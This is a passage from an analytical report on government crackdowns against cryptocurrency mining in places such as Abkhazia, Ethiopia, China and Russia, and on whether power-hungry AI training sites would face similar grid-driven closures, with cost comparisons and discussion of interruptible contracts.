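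The worst shortage of that period came when the Enguri hydroelectric plant, Abkhazia's main source of power, closed for tunnel repairs in early 2021. It was due to stay shut until May. Mikhail Logua, the head of the state power company Chernomorenergo, told IWPR that electricity use had stayed as high as the year before despite pandemic shutdowns, and he blamed mining. His inference is reasonable, though people stuck at home also use more electricity.

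Enforcement was weak. OC Media reported that officers who raided a farm could legally only switch off the machines and put a paper seal on them, and that mining resumed as soon as they left. In early 2021 the president, Aslan Bzhania, proposed fines of one to five million roubles ($13,000 to $67,000) and confiscation if an owner reconnected the machines. Consumption fell after he announced the bill, so the threat seems to have had some effect.

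But it also moved mining into homes. Owners of large mining farms sold their machines, and people who barely knew what mining was began buying them. Residents of one five-storey building pooled their money to put a machine in the basement, hoping to earn enough in six months to lay asphalt outside.

These buyers complicate the third premise. Political parties, officials and many ordinary people in Abkhazia blamed miners for the blackouts, more clearly than people seem to have in Kosovo or Kazakhstan. But some of the households losing power had come to earn income from mining. An outright ban was easier to support when it didn't mean giving up one's own machine.

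### Farms split on paper

By early 2025, the owner of a mining farm in Abkhazia risked criminal charges only if the farm used more than 300 kilowatts, according to JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*. That is about 86 machines drawing 3.5 kilowatts each, the kind a Sukhumi resident called Beslan kept on his balcony. Interior minister Robert Kiut complained that whenever police found a farm that large, it turned out to have several owners, each with a share of the load too small for a criminal case. He proposed prosecuting whoever owned or rented the building instead.

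Many farms were small enough not to need the trick. In early 2026, police found one in the Ochamchira district with 49 machines drawing about 162 kilowatts, little more than half the threshold. It was in a barn and had an industrial transformer illegally connected to the grid, according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* (2026).

The penalties also applied only to illegal connections to Chernomorenergo's grid, so anyone with a small hydroelectric plant could mine freely. Inspectors had filled a warehouse with confiscated machines that they could not destroy without a court order. Otar Khetsia, the head of customs, doubted that tougher laws would help when, he said, "we don't catch or prosecute murderers."

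Corruption may matter more than any gap in the law. *Corrupt and occupation aspects of energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2021), by the Democracy Research Institute, a Georgian organisation, asserts that owners of mining farms shared their profits with officials and the police. The institute is hardly neutral, since Georgia regards Abkhazia as its own territory under Russian occupation, but Abkhazians make the same accusation. Inal Khashig, a local newspaper editor, argued in late 2024 that the authorities must already know where the big farms were. The government in Sukhumi controls its territory but apparently not all of its officials, whereas the government in Pristina had trouble enforcing its rules in northern Kosovo because many people there rejected its authority.

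### The winter of 2024

The reservoir at Enguri was very low in late 2024. In November, protesters stormed government buildings over a planned agreement that would have given Russian investors special rights, and Bzhania resigned. Russia had been funding much of Abkhazia's budget and supplying power in winter, but it suspended almost all the funding and was by then charging market prices for electricity. Caucasus Watch's *Occupied Abkhazia in Crisis* (2024) reported that a night's supply cost 8 to 10 million roubles and the daytime supply about 30 million. Abkhazia could not afford electricity for most of the day, so Chernomorenergo bought only the night supply, and people had about three hours of electricity during the day.

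The authorities tried switching off the internet at night to stop the mining. This cuts off hidden machines without anyone having to find them, but it also affects petrol stations, cash machines, shops and hotels. Internet providers objected to their losses.

On 19 December lawmakers met to discuss a ban on mining. RFE/RL's *Lawmaker Shot Dead In Parliament Of Georgia's Breakaway Abkhazia* (2024) reports that during a disagreement one lawmaker shot another in the arm and killed a third who tried to intervene. Eyewitnesses told JAMnews that the argument was over whether to ban mining completely or allow it at small hydroelectric plants. Benson (2024), in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*, calls the motive unclear but thinks it was probably linked to the economic crisis, since the blackouts were costing influential groups money while bitcoin was at a record price. The bill had passed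 its first reading before the killing but still hadn't had a second in early 2025.

The head of Chernomorenergo put the miners' consumption at 350 million kilowatt-hours, which JAMnews reported as more than half of the electricity deficit. That is an average load of 40 MW if it covers a year, or nearly 160 MW if it covers only three winter months. A year is more likely, because Caucasus Watch, citing Abkhazian media, gives a separate figure of about a million kilowatt-hours a day, or 42 MW. It puts the yearly deficit at 700 to 750 million kilowatt-hours.

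A load of 40 MW could come from about 12,000 machines drawing 3.3 kW each. The authorities found 2,059 in 2024, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025), and seized another 93 by March 2025. Dzhansukh Nanba, then energy minister, admitted that the consumption figures showed mining was still going on.

A later energy minister, Batal Mushba, has said that mining is past its peak, which he thinks was in 2022. Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025) reports that electricity use fell from almost 3 billion kilowatt-hours that year to almost 2.1 billion in 2025. The average load therefore fell by about 100 MW, close to what Djopua's imported machines would use. But long blackouts in early 2025 also reduced consumption. According to the same article, Chernomorenergo's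 data don't show whether mining caused the shortages.

| Mining load | Average power | Compared with demand |
|---|---|---|
| Machines seized in Kosovo by 12 January 2022 | 0.65–1.4 MW | 0.05–0.12% of peak demand |
| All mining in Abkhazia, late 2024 | about 40 MW | 10% of winter use, or 17% of the 2025 average |
| All mining in Abkhazia in 2022, if it explains the whole fall since | about 100 MW | 30% of the 2022 average |

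The first row leaves out machines that Kosovo's police never found, but adding any plausible number of them would not close the gap between Kosovo and Abkhazia. Abkhazia had good reason to treat mining as a major cause of its shortages, and mining continued despite years of bans. Without mining, Abkhazia would still have had half of its deficit.

### Meters instead of raids

Metering is the most promising measure in Abkhazia, and it would be useful even if nobody mined. Chernomorenergo is installing smart meters in every home and planned to have 60,000 in place by the end of 2026, according to *От ремонта сетей к точному учету* (2026) from Apsnypress, the official news agency. Other meters measure the power going into each part of the network. If much more goes in than the customers' meters record, there is a leak or an illegal connection, and inspectors know roughly where to look. Earlier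 they had to go door to door. ForkLog's *In Abkhazia, miners face threat of equipment destruction* reported that they checked 1,112 flats, 712 houses and 405 basements in Sukhumi.

By September 2026 the company had installed about 26,000 meters and was collecting roughly 70% of what customers owed, Apsnypress reported. President Badra Gunba said some people were resisting installation. To soften the change, the government has halved the bills of rural teachers, large families, single mothers and people with the most severe disabilities, a much narrower subsidy than nearly free power for everyone.

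In October the agency credited the meters with cutting the load on the grid by 30% to 40% (Apsnypress gives no dates or baseline for the comparison). A cut of that size in the whole territory's average load in 2025 would be 70 to 95 MW, well above the estimate of 40 MW for mining. Mining may have been larger than officials thought, or households may also have been using a lot of power that they didn't want to pay for. Both are likely when electricity is almost free. The figure may also apply only to the districts where installation is finished, since much of the east is still waiting for meters.

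Mining hasn't disappeared. In September 2026 police seized 45 connected machines from a house in one village, according to Apsnypress's *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в селе Пакуашь* (2026), and in November they found three running in a flat in the town of Tkuarchal, as Caucasian Knot reported. A fault at Enguri, not mining, caused the biggest blackout of the year. It left the whole of Abkhazia without power for more than three hours on the night of 23–24 July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минэнерго* (2026).

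### Did Russia force the bans?

One miner told OC Media in 2021 that there would be "no hunt for miners" if Abkhazia didn't depend on Russian electricity. He said the authorities would put up with low voltage and blackouts, but "Russia sets its own conditions". If he was right, Russia influenced Abkhazia's ban, whereas the fourth premise requires a purely domestic decision.

Russia certainly influenced the timing. In 2020 and 2021 it promised Abkhazia up to 800 million kilowatt-hours of electricity while Enguri was under repair, and Abkhazia was on course to use it up early. Such a limit gives a government a strong reason to look for waste. But the limit applied equally to miners, heaters and street lights, so it doesn't count as outside pressure on mining specifically.

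The clearest case of Russian coercion was the loss of Russian electricity in late 2024, which Vartanyan (2025), in *Moscow Has Run Out of Patience in Abkhazia*, describes as retaliation for the protests that brought down Bzhania. Russia cited unpaid bills. Benson gives more weight to the low water at Enguri, and says the lack of Russian money kept Abkhazia from buying replacement electricity. Both describe a dispute over Russian investment and political influence rather than mining. Moscow restored the supply just before the New Year, and neither account mentions any promise about mining in return.

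Some evidence also counts against the miner's explanation. Abkhazia approved special tariffs for miners in 2022, and that November it received extra power from Russia for the third time in two years. A strict Russian condition against mining would be hard to reconcile with either decision. The terms of the supply agreements are not public, though, so an informal demand remains possible. Russia has restricted mining in several of its own regions and would have had an obvious reason to object to it in Abkhazia.

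Russian help kept mining going for much of this time. Russia began supplying free electricity on 23 December 2024. Chernomorenergo expected the 327 million kilowatt-hours to last until about 18 February, which works out to about 5.7 million a day. If miners were still using a million a day, they used the equivalent of about a sixth of the free supply. Russia was in effect paying for bitcoins that belonged to people in Abkhazia. It gave more free power in spring 2025 and extended the deliveries again in January 2026.

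Abkhazia therefore only weakly supports the fourth premise. Its own shortages and politics are enough to explain the bans, but another state could have forced them at almost any point by threatening to withhold electricity. Kosovo is stronger evidence because it bought its imported electricity at market prices, and there is no sign that a supplier asked it to ban mining.

The same dependence would limit Abkhazia as a refuge for AI training. A 100 MW training site would use more than 40% of the territory's average load in 2025, and in a dry winter much of that power would have to come from Russia. Abkhazia has a contract to buy Russian power commercially for the winter of 2026–27, according to Pronedra's *Абхазия договорилась с Россией о закупке электроэнергии на зиму* (2026). In early November it had not needed any, because the reservoir's water level was almost 44 metres higher than a year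 before.

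## Whether the pattern holds in other mining countries

Kazakhstan, Iran, Kosovo and Abkhazia cannot show how often hosts with cheap power crack down on miners, because these four became known through their crackdowns. A news search for mining crackdowns would find them whether the world had five such hosts or fifty. Adding more crackdowns to the list doesn't help. *Ethiopia Flirts with a ‘Kazakhstan Moment’ as Bitcoin Miners Weigh Exit* (Awol, 2025) lists Kuwait, which banned all mining in May 2025, and Venezuela, but both come from the same kind of search. To estimate how common crackdowns are, one has to choose places for a reason other than a crackdown and then check how many had one.

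### The biggest hosts of 2021

One way to choose countries for comparison is by how much mining they host. In early 2021, most of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China, the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia. The table compares Cambridge data from that year, most of it presented by Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with Philpot's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The two sources use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

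| Host | April 2021 | August 2021 | Third quarter of 2026 | Restrictions since April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 45% | 0% | 12.2% | National ban |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 36.7% | No national ban |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | under 1.7% | Rationing, then licences |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 17.2% | Bans in some regions |

Three of the four restricted mining, so crackdowns seem to be common among large hosts. But none got rid of it, and Russia's share has grown. Four countries are a very small sample, and the United States does not have especially weak rules. Starting from today's largest hosts would bias the count the other way, because it would leave out countries that have driven their miners out.

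### China's ban and where the miners went

China's ban had little to do with blackouts. In May 2021 the State Council's committee on financial stability ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, which it presented as protection against financial risk. That September the national planning agency added that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy. Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap coal power, had begun closing its crypto mines in the spring after missing its energy-saving targets. These reasons were all domestic, as the fourth premise requires, but the ban isn't evidence that shortages lead to bans.

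The American and Kazakh shares of world mining both more than doubled between April and August. Part of that rise came from machines shutting down elsewhere, which increases a country's share even if no machines move there. Rauchs also noted that the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia had been gaining share before the crackdown. But many machines did move, and some Chinese firms later went on to Ethiopia.

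Mining then came back to China, or had never entirely left. Philpot estimated that the country had 145 million TH/s in late 2025, 14.1% of the world total. ForkLog later reported a fall from 125 million to 120 million, which experts linked to police raids in Xinjiang that December. By the third quarter of 2026, the estimate was down to 115 million. That is still almost as much as the whole world had at the end of August 2021, about 121 million TH/s on the Cambridge figures. Most of the growth came from newer machines. At the current global average efficiency, Chinese miners would draw about 2,300 MW.

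The ban cut China's share of mining by nearly three-quarters. But five years later, China still had more illegal mining than most countries have legal mining, despite being one of the world's most powerful states. It is unclear whether officials cannot find the machines or choose not to look. Either way, a national ban is weak evidence that a country is closed to miners.

### Russia closes regions, not the country

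Russia's government has banned mining region by region. It started with places such as Buryatia, the south of Irkutsk region, Dagestan and Chechnya, then added Moscow, the surrounding region and part of Kursk region, according to Business FM's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026). The ban in and around Moscow took effect on 15 August 2026 and runs until the end of 2032.

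The government acted before any shortage there. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in June 2026 that the energy ministry had argued, in a note to the draft order, that without a year-round ban, energy-intensive mines connecting to the grid could leave these areas short of capacity. Several of the Kursk districts lie on the Ukrainian border, so the war may also have affected supply there.

Awol reported that by late 2025, ten regions had mining bans lasting until 2031. Yet Philpot's estimates of the whole country's hashrate barely changed, from 160 million TH/s at the end of 2025 to 162 million in the third quarter of 2026. Miners may have moved to other regions or kept mining illegally where it was banned.

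This matters for the argument about refuges because a company looking for power needs only one open region. AI rules usually apply to a whole country, so a developer who moved to Russia to avoid another country's rules could do so from any region, including an open one. In a large country, a local power shortage may affect only where the computing is done.

### Malaysia's raids

Crypto mining is legal in Malaysia. Police there have destroyed confiscated machines with a steamroller in front of the press, but ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) explains that they are after people who bypass their meters or tap power lines. Between 2022 and May 2026 they seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, about 25 per raid, and arrested 629 people.

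Subsidised tariffs already make power cheap in Malaysia, and miners who steal it avoid their largest cost. DW reported that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost more than $1 billion to illegal mining between 2020 and August 2025 and found it at 13,827 premises, an average loss of more than $70,000 per site. The utility detected 610 thefts in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from better detection, but the raids have not ended the thefts.

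Malaysia therefore shouldn't count as a country that turned against mining. Its government wants miners to pay for their electricity, and those who do can stay. If paying were enough to protect miners everywhere, the crackdowns in Iran and Abkhazia would be weak evidence of the risk to companies that sign contracts and pay their bills.

### Ethiopia cuts off its best customers

Ethiopia's miners did sign contracts, and they paid in dollars, which the country needs for imports. The government legalised industrial mining in 2022 under the name "data mining", and by early 2024 it had licensed at least 21 firms, all but two of them Chinese. Much of the hydropower they bought had been "wasted due to a lack of transmission infrastructure", according to The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin*. A tariff of about 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour also let miners use old machines for longer. The Chinese-founded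 company BIT Mining moved its older models there for that reason, according to Singapore's NTU (2025).

The state power company, Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), earned $220 million from miners in the fiscal year that ended in July 2025 and more than $300 million in the next. That was about 35% of its revenue, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026).

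Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP) was already trying to limit crypto mining. Mariblock's *Ethiopia halts new crypto mining permits as power capacity reaches limit* reported that 25 firms were operating and nearly 20 more were waiting when EEP stopped issuing power permits. The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reported that in August 2025 EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said the utility also intended to end existing contracts and called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency. A few weeks later, a state minister of finance said miners were still welcome if they used power that would otherwise be wasted.

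That autumn EEP announced three price rises, of about 30%, 24% and 28%, the last due in July 2027. Together they would take the tariff to 6.5 cents, more than even the newer machine in the earlier comparison earned in December 2026. QRB Labs, the only mining company founded by Ethiopians, told Awol that over 90% of the country's mining could become unprofitable by 2027. The company would benefit from lower prices, but these figures support its claim if the hashprice stays this low. The rises may not have taken effect, because Capital Newspaper still gave the price as 3.2 cents in September 2026.

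Ethiopia's computing power still grew at first, from about 20 million TH/s in late 2025 (Philpot's estimate) to 27.5 million TH/s in January 2026 (Hashrate Index's estimate).

The rains then came late, and the flow of water into the dams that supply about 95% of EEP's electricity fell by about a fifth. EEP cut the miners' supply in steps to 75%, 50% and finally 23% of what their contracts promised. The contracts had promised 98%. Yaregal (2026) reported in *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals* that Ashebir disclosed the last cut on 28 August. Miners complained, but he said he would not restore their supply "while leaving our people in the dark".

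The size of the mining load helps explain his choice. If miners paid $300 million at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, they used about 9.4 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average load of nearly 1,100 MW. EEP plans to generate 32.1 billion kilowatt-hours in the fiscal year that began in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia to Regulate Dam Water Use As Rain Deficit Raises Power-Generation Concerns* (2026). Cutting the miners from 98% to 23% would save 7.2 billion kilowatt-hours over a full year, or 22% of that plan. EEP could make up for roughly the whole loss of water by cutting off a few dozen companies whose locations it already knew.

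(Capital Newspaper reported that mines running at full capacity use nearly a third of Ethiopia's installed 9,752 MW. That can't be right for their actual use, since a load of 3,200 MW running all year would take almost everything EEP plans to generate. A third of the electricity is much closer.)

### After the Ethiopian cuts

Ashebir said he would review the cuts in October, after the rainy season. EEP does not appear to have announced a decision. In September its communications director said EEP was ready to take measures "up to outright termination" if the drought got worse.

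EEP's accounts for July to early October suggest roughly how much revenue it lost to the cuts. Capital Newspaper's *EEP’s power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) reported total revenue of 31 billion birr, of which technology companies seem to have provided 26.7%. If these were mostly miners, they paid about 8.3 billion birr, a third less than the previous year's quarterly average of 12.6 billion. If they had received 23% of their contracted power for the whole period, at the old prices, they would have paid about 3 billion. So either the deepest cuts came late in the quarter or higher prices offset part of the lost revenue.

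The company's revenue was still 14% above target and 4 billion birr higher than a year earlier. It also kept exporting about 9% of its electricity to neighbouring countries, although Ashebir had called both exports and mining "secondary priorities". Export customers have a protection that mining firms lack, because they are other states' utilities and breaking their contracts might have caused a diplomatic dispute.

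One 80 MW mine in Ethiopia may now change hands or close. On 28 September 2026 its power supplier gave the owner ten days to pay its outstanding bills and threatened to seize collateral. BitFuFu, a Singapore-based mining company listed in New York, had agreed to buy a majority stake in the owner. Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026) reported that BitFuFu might drop the purchase and demand its money and machines back. BitFuFu has about 13,700 machines at the site, with a book value of $1.74 million, or $127 each.

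The rationing may not have caused that dispute. Machines of this generation typically use around 30 joules per terahash. At the hashprice in early December 2026, they would bring in only 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the old Ethiopian tariff. If mining in Ethiopia shrinks this winter, the low hashprice is as likely a cause as the drought.

Even so, Ethiopia is strong evidence for the fourth premise. EEP broke its promises to customers who provided a third of its income, and it did so for domestic reasons. It acted on weather forecasts, before households ran short of power. As in Kazakhstan, the authorities didn't need public anger to act. The fifth premise is still open, because nobody knows whether the miners will get their power back when the reservoirs fill.

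### Hosts that kept their miners

Bernardo Medina ran seven mines in Venezuela with a combined load of nearly 30 MW. After the authorities raided them, he moved to Ethiopia. He told Awol that he paid a $200,000 deposit there for a permit he never received. He then went to the United States, looking for "regulatory certainty".

BitFuFu also mines in the United States, where it accepts power interruptions in exchange for a lower price. According to *BitFuFu's Cloud Customers Spent a Quarter of What They Did a Year Ago*, such arrangements in Oklahoma have cut its power cost to about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the Ethiopian tariff. Unlike the Ethiopian contracts, which promised nearly uninterrupted supply, the American terms include interruptions from the start.

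Texas has developed this approach furthest, with changing wholesale prices and peak charges that already make miners switch off on summer afternoons. Riot Platforms, one of the state's biggest miners, reported $31.7 million in credits for August 2023, mostly for selling pre-purchased power back to the market during a heatwave. That was more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoins it mined that month. The grid operator got its power back without a ban, though Texans can reasonably object to paying miners so much to stand idle.

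Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires new sites drawing 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. This gives Texas the power that KEGOC used in Kazakhstan, but companies know about it before they build.

Texas, however, is a weaker test than it looks. The blackout of February 2021 came before most of the miners arrived, so few Texans had reason to blame mining. Miners also make up only a few per cent of the state's peak electricity demand. Some American miners are now leaving the business anyway, because AI companies will pay more for their grid connections.

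Paraguay, a poorer country, has kept its miners without such a market. It owns half of Itaipu, a giant hydroelectric dam on the border with Brazil, and for decades its share of the output has far exceeded its needs. Philpot puts Paraguay's mining at 44 million TH/s, up from 40 million in late 2025. At the world's average efficiency, that mining would draw nearly 900 MW in a country whose own peak demand is around 5,000 MW.

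In April 2024 a group of Paraguayan senators proposed a temporary ban on crypto mining, complaining that illegal mines were causing power cuts. Congress didn't adopt it. Instead, the state utility, ANDE, raised miners' tariffs by up to 14%, and lawmakers increased the penalties for stealing power. Because Paraguay had surplus electricity, the government could earn money from legal miners without taking power from anyone else. But the country's demand is growing quickly, and officials expect the surplus to disappear within several years.

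Bhutan's government mines cryptocurrency itself through its sovereign wealth fund, Druk Holding and Investments, which revealed in 2023 that it had been mining for several years with the country's hydropower. Bhutan has plenty of water in summer, but in winter the rivers run low and it imports electricity from India. Because the state owns the machines, it can turn them off for the winter without breaking a contract, and it keeps the profit in summer. This arrangement is of little use to an outside company trying to escape restrictions elsewhere, unless the fund takes it on as a partner.

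### What separates closing from staying open

Payment alone doesn't explain whether miners kept their power. Paying for electricity was enough to protect miners in Malaysia but not in Ethiopia, and some of Kosovo's miners paid their bills too. The size of the load doesn't explain it either, since Kosovo banned mining that used perhaps a thousandth of its peak demand, while Paraguay kept mining that used almost a fifth of its own. State ownership of the power company can help or hurt miners. EEP had a strong financial reason to keep supplying them, but a state company also answers to a government that wants to prevent outages.

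Places tended to keep their miners if they had spare power in every season, as in Paraguay, or could cut the miners' power on terms agreed beforehand, as in Texas. Ethiopia had a surplus only while the rains lasted, and its contracts promised miners almost full supply. Abkhazia and Iran had neither a dependable surplus nor any agreement with most of their miners.

The length of the shortage also matters. A discount can be enough to get miners to stop for a few hours, as in Texas. But a dry year in Ethiopia means months without most of the contracted power, and a miner would want a much larger discount to agree to that.

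Some countries don't fit the pattern. China banned mining for reasons that had little to do with surplus electricity or contracts, and Russia restricted mining in Moscow in anticipation of a shortage. Kazakhstan has started offering miners ten-year contracts while it is still short of electricity. Surplus electricity and contracts seem to affect how likely a host country is to restrict mining, but a government can override them in either direction.

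The evidence for these two conditions is thin. They come from looking at about ten places after the fact, and with so few cases it is easy to find a pair that sorts most of them correctly. Texas, Paraguay and Bhutan also share a flaw with the four crackdowns, since all of them were chosen because of their outcomes. Texas differs from Ethiopia in its wealth, courts and grid size, any of which might matter more than the contracts.

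Ethiopia and Paraguay will be better tests, because the outcome is still unknown in both. If the explanation is right, EEP should restore at least some of the miners' supply after a good rainy season. Paraguay should start rationing its miners once its surplus is gone, unless by then it has moved them to contracts that allow their power to be interrupted.

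## How AI training differs from mining as a load on the grid

The model grid described earlier has 50 MW to spare on its coldest evening. A new 100 MW site would leave it 50 MW short, whether the site mines bitcoin or trains an AI model. To that extent, the sixth premise, that AI training resembles mining in the respects that led to the crackdowns, is true. But the owner of an AI site earns far more from each kilowatt-hour than a miner does, can't easily move, and often has the government's support.

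### The same 100 MW put to two uses

Suppose a mining company and an AI company each draw 100 MW around the clock and pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $44 million.

The mining company could run about 27,400 of the newer S21 XP machines. By Belov's figures for 6 December 2026, each brings in $5.14 a day, or $51.5 million a year for the whole fleet. Assuming the machines cost $15 per TH/s and the buildings and electrical equipment cost another $50 million, the mine would cost about $160 million.

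A 100 MW AI site would cost roughly $3.9 billion, about 24 times as much as the mine. This is based on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that capital costs are typically $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads take about an eighth of the site's electricity, which leaves some 88 MW for the servers.

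AI companies often rent out chips by the hour, which gives a simple way to calculate their revenue:

revenue per kWh = rental price of a chip-hour ÷ kilowatts drawn per chip.

The kilowatts counted for each chip also have to cover the rest of the server, the switches that connect servers, cooling, lighting and power losses, all of which Epoch AI includes. For the B200, a recent Nvidia chip, 2 kilowatts is a reasonable round figure, about half of it for the chip itself. At that figure, the site holds about 50,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a B200 rental price of $3.68 an hour for April 2026, which is $1.84 per kilowatt-hour at 2 kilowatts per chip.

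Companies don't rent out every chip all the time at that price. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) divided the AI cloud revenue of several listed companies by their estimated power use and got 81 cents to $1.21 per kilowatt-hour, with a median of 94 cents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100 MW site to take in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour. The table uses the two lower figures.

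| | 100 MW of mining | 100 MW of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | about $160 million | about $3.9 billion |
| Revenue per kWh | 5.9 cents | 94 cents to $1.84 |
| Electricity as a share of total yearly cost | about half | about 6% |
| Yearly revenue left after paying 5 cents for power | $8 million | $780 million to $1.57 billion |
| Yearly revenue left after paying 10 cents | a loss of $36 million | $740 million to $1.52 billion |

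The figures for electricity's share of total cost are rough. For AI, the share is about 7% at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on the inputs to Epoch AI's estimate that a large American site costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including the cost of capital. For mining, the share depends on what the owner paid for the machines. It is about half if they cost $15 per TH/s and last four years, but nearly all if they were as cheap as BitFuFu's in Ethiopia.

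If the tariff doubles to 10 cents, the miner switches off. The AI company's costs rise by about 6%, which can still hurt a weak company. For a company that earns the median 94 cents per kilowatt-hour, annual profit would fall by half from about $86 million. But it would keep running, because it has already bought the chips and would still earn nine times what it pays for each kilowatt-hour.

High revenue doesn't guarantee a profit. Bitdeer, a mining company that also rents out AI chips, had the highest AI revenue per megawatt-hour in TheEnergyMag's comparison, but its AI business still lost money. Rental prices could also fall, though they would have to drop about 95% from the median before an existing site's revenue no longer covered power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

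AI chip rental prices were rising in 2026. SemiAnalysis put contract prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1.45 to $2.00 an hour in December 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median posted price for the newest group of chips reached $5.45 in November, up from $2.12 two years earlier, although the chips on offer changed in between. The hashprice, which is what miners earn per unit of computing power, fell by half between the end of August and early December.

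### How high a price would keep AI out?

A tariff too low to make an existing site switch off can still stop anyone from building a new one. An AI company earning 94 cents per kilowatt-hour could keep running at any tariff below that, less a little for staff and repairs, but it would cover the cost of the site and its chips only if power cost less than about 15 cents. At the April rental price of $1.84, with every chip rented, the limit for building rises to about $1 per kilowatt-hour. On the assumptions above, a new mine would need power at little more than 1 cent.

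Several of the measures that hurt miners would therefore hardly affect AI. Ethiopia's planned 2027 tariff of 6.5 cents would be an ordinary price for an AI developer. Kazakhstan's charge of 2 tenge would take about 0.5% of the median AI company's revenue. Kosovo's rule that miners must buy power at market prices might keep AI out in a crisis like the one in 2022, when imports cost 20 to 40 euro cents, but not in a normal year.

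This makes high power prices much less likely to shut down AI training. It also means that rising prices won't limit AI's demand until other customers have cut theirs, so the second premise, that the load outgrows the grid, may be truer of AI than of mining. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for AI chips will find customers, "whatever the power costs".

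AI companies' money helps the grid only if the utility charges them enough. At Abkhazia's tariff of half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the utility would lose as much on each kilowatt-hour sold to an AI company as it does on one sold to a miner. Charging AI companies the full cost of supply would solve that problem, and it would be easier than charging every household that much.

American miners have been shifting some of their grid capacity from mining to AI. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (April 2026) reported that the big mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. TheEnergyMag estimated that listed miners cut their computing power by 15% in the first half of 2026 and redirected much of the electricity to AI.

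Many miners have become landlords. They provide a building, cooling and power, and the tenant brings the chips. In early September, TheEnergyMag put the median rent at about 17.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly what Bitmain's best new mining machine earned per kilowatt-hour. By 6 December, a fall in the hashprice had cut the machine's earnings to about 8.4 cents, while the landlords' rents were fixed for years. Many of these leases also let the landlord pass the electricity bill on to the tenant, so a higher tariff may not affect the landlord.

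### Stopping a training run

A mining machine can stop at any moment without losing earlier work, because each guess is independent of the last. In a training run, the chips work together to adjust the same model repeatedly, and each adjustment builds on the ones before it. The operator therefore regularly saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint. If the power fails, the run loses everything since the last checkpoint and then needs time to reload and restart.

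If the 100 MW site saves its state every hour and takes half an hour to restart, a sudden outage wastes an average of one hour of computing, half in lost work and half in restarting. At the April rental price, an hour of 50,000 chips is worth $184,000. With a few minutes' warning, the operator can save first and lose only the restart, worth $92,000. In both cases the operator also loses what the chips would have earned during the outage.

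Training runs already continue despite many interruptions. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 466 interruptions, most caused by equipment faults, in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A few planned stops each winter would add little to this disruption.

Long shortages are much more expensive. If a utility cut both sites to 23% of their supply for three months, a cut as deep as Ethiopia's last one, the mine would waste about $6 million in equipment costs and the AI site about $130 million. A training run planned for three months would take 13 months on 23% of its power, and competitors might release better models in that time.

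An AI developer would therefore leave an unreliable host earlier than a miner would, or never go there. This makes closure more likely, since closure includes a supply too unreliable to use. It also gives the developer a reason to insist on a firm contract or its own generators before building.

### Cutting AI's load at the peak

A 100 MW site could prevent every power cut on the model grid's coldest day by using 180 megawatt-hours less. This would cost miners on Abkhazia's tariff under $10,000 in profit, but an AI company would give up $170,000 to $330,000 of revenue, so a utility could hardly afford to pay it to stop. The utility could instead make these reductions a condition of connecting the site, and the company would probably accept a few such days a year to start earning sooner.

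In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility in Phoenix, Arizona, to test a way of cutting an AI cluster's power use without shutting it down. The cluster had 256 chips and was running several kinds of AI work. Emerald's software sorted the jobs by how much delay they could tolerate, then slowed or paused the flexible ones and left the urgent ones alone. The cluster used 25% less power for three hours of peak demand, and the jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits.

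A 25% cut at the 100 MW site would cover the model grid's 20 MW shortfall in four of the hours, but only half of the 50 MW shortfall in the other two. The Phoenix trial was also tiny, with 256 chips that draw perhaps half a megawatt. It had a mixture of jobs to choose from, whereas a large training run is one job in which every chip waits for the slowest. The operator can lower the power limit of all the chips together, which usually reduces speed by less than it reduces power, but the trial doesn't show how well that would work for a 100 MW run.

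Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could fit in about 110,000 MW of new data centres if the centres drew less power from the grid 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. They suggest using on-site batteries, moving work to quieter hours, and sending it to regions with lower demand. The last option suits a cloud company answering requests at many sites better than it suits a single training run.

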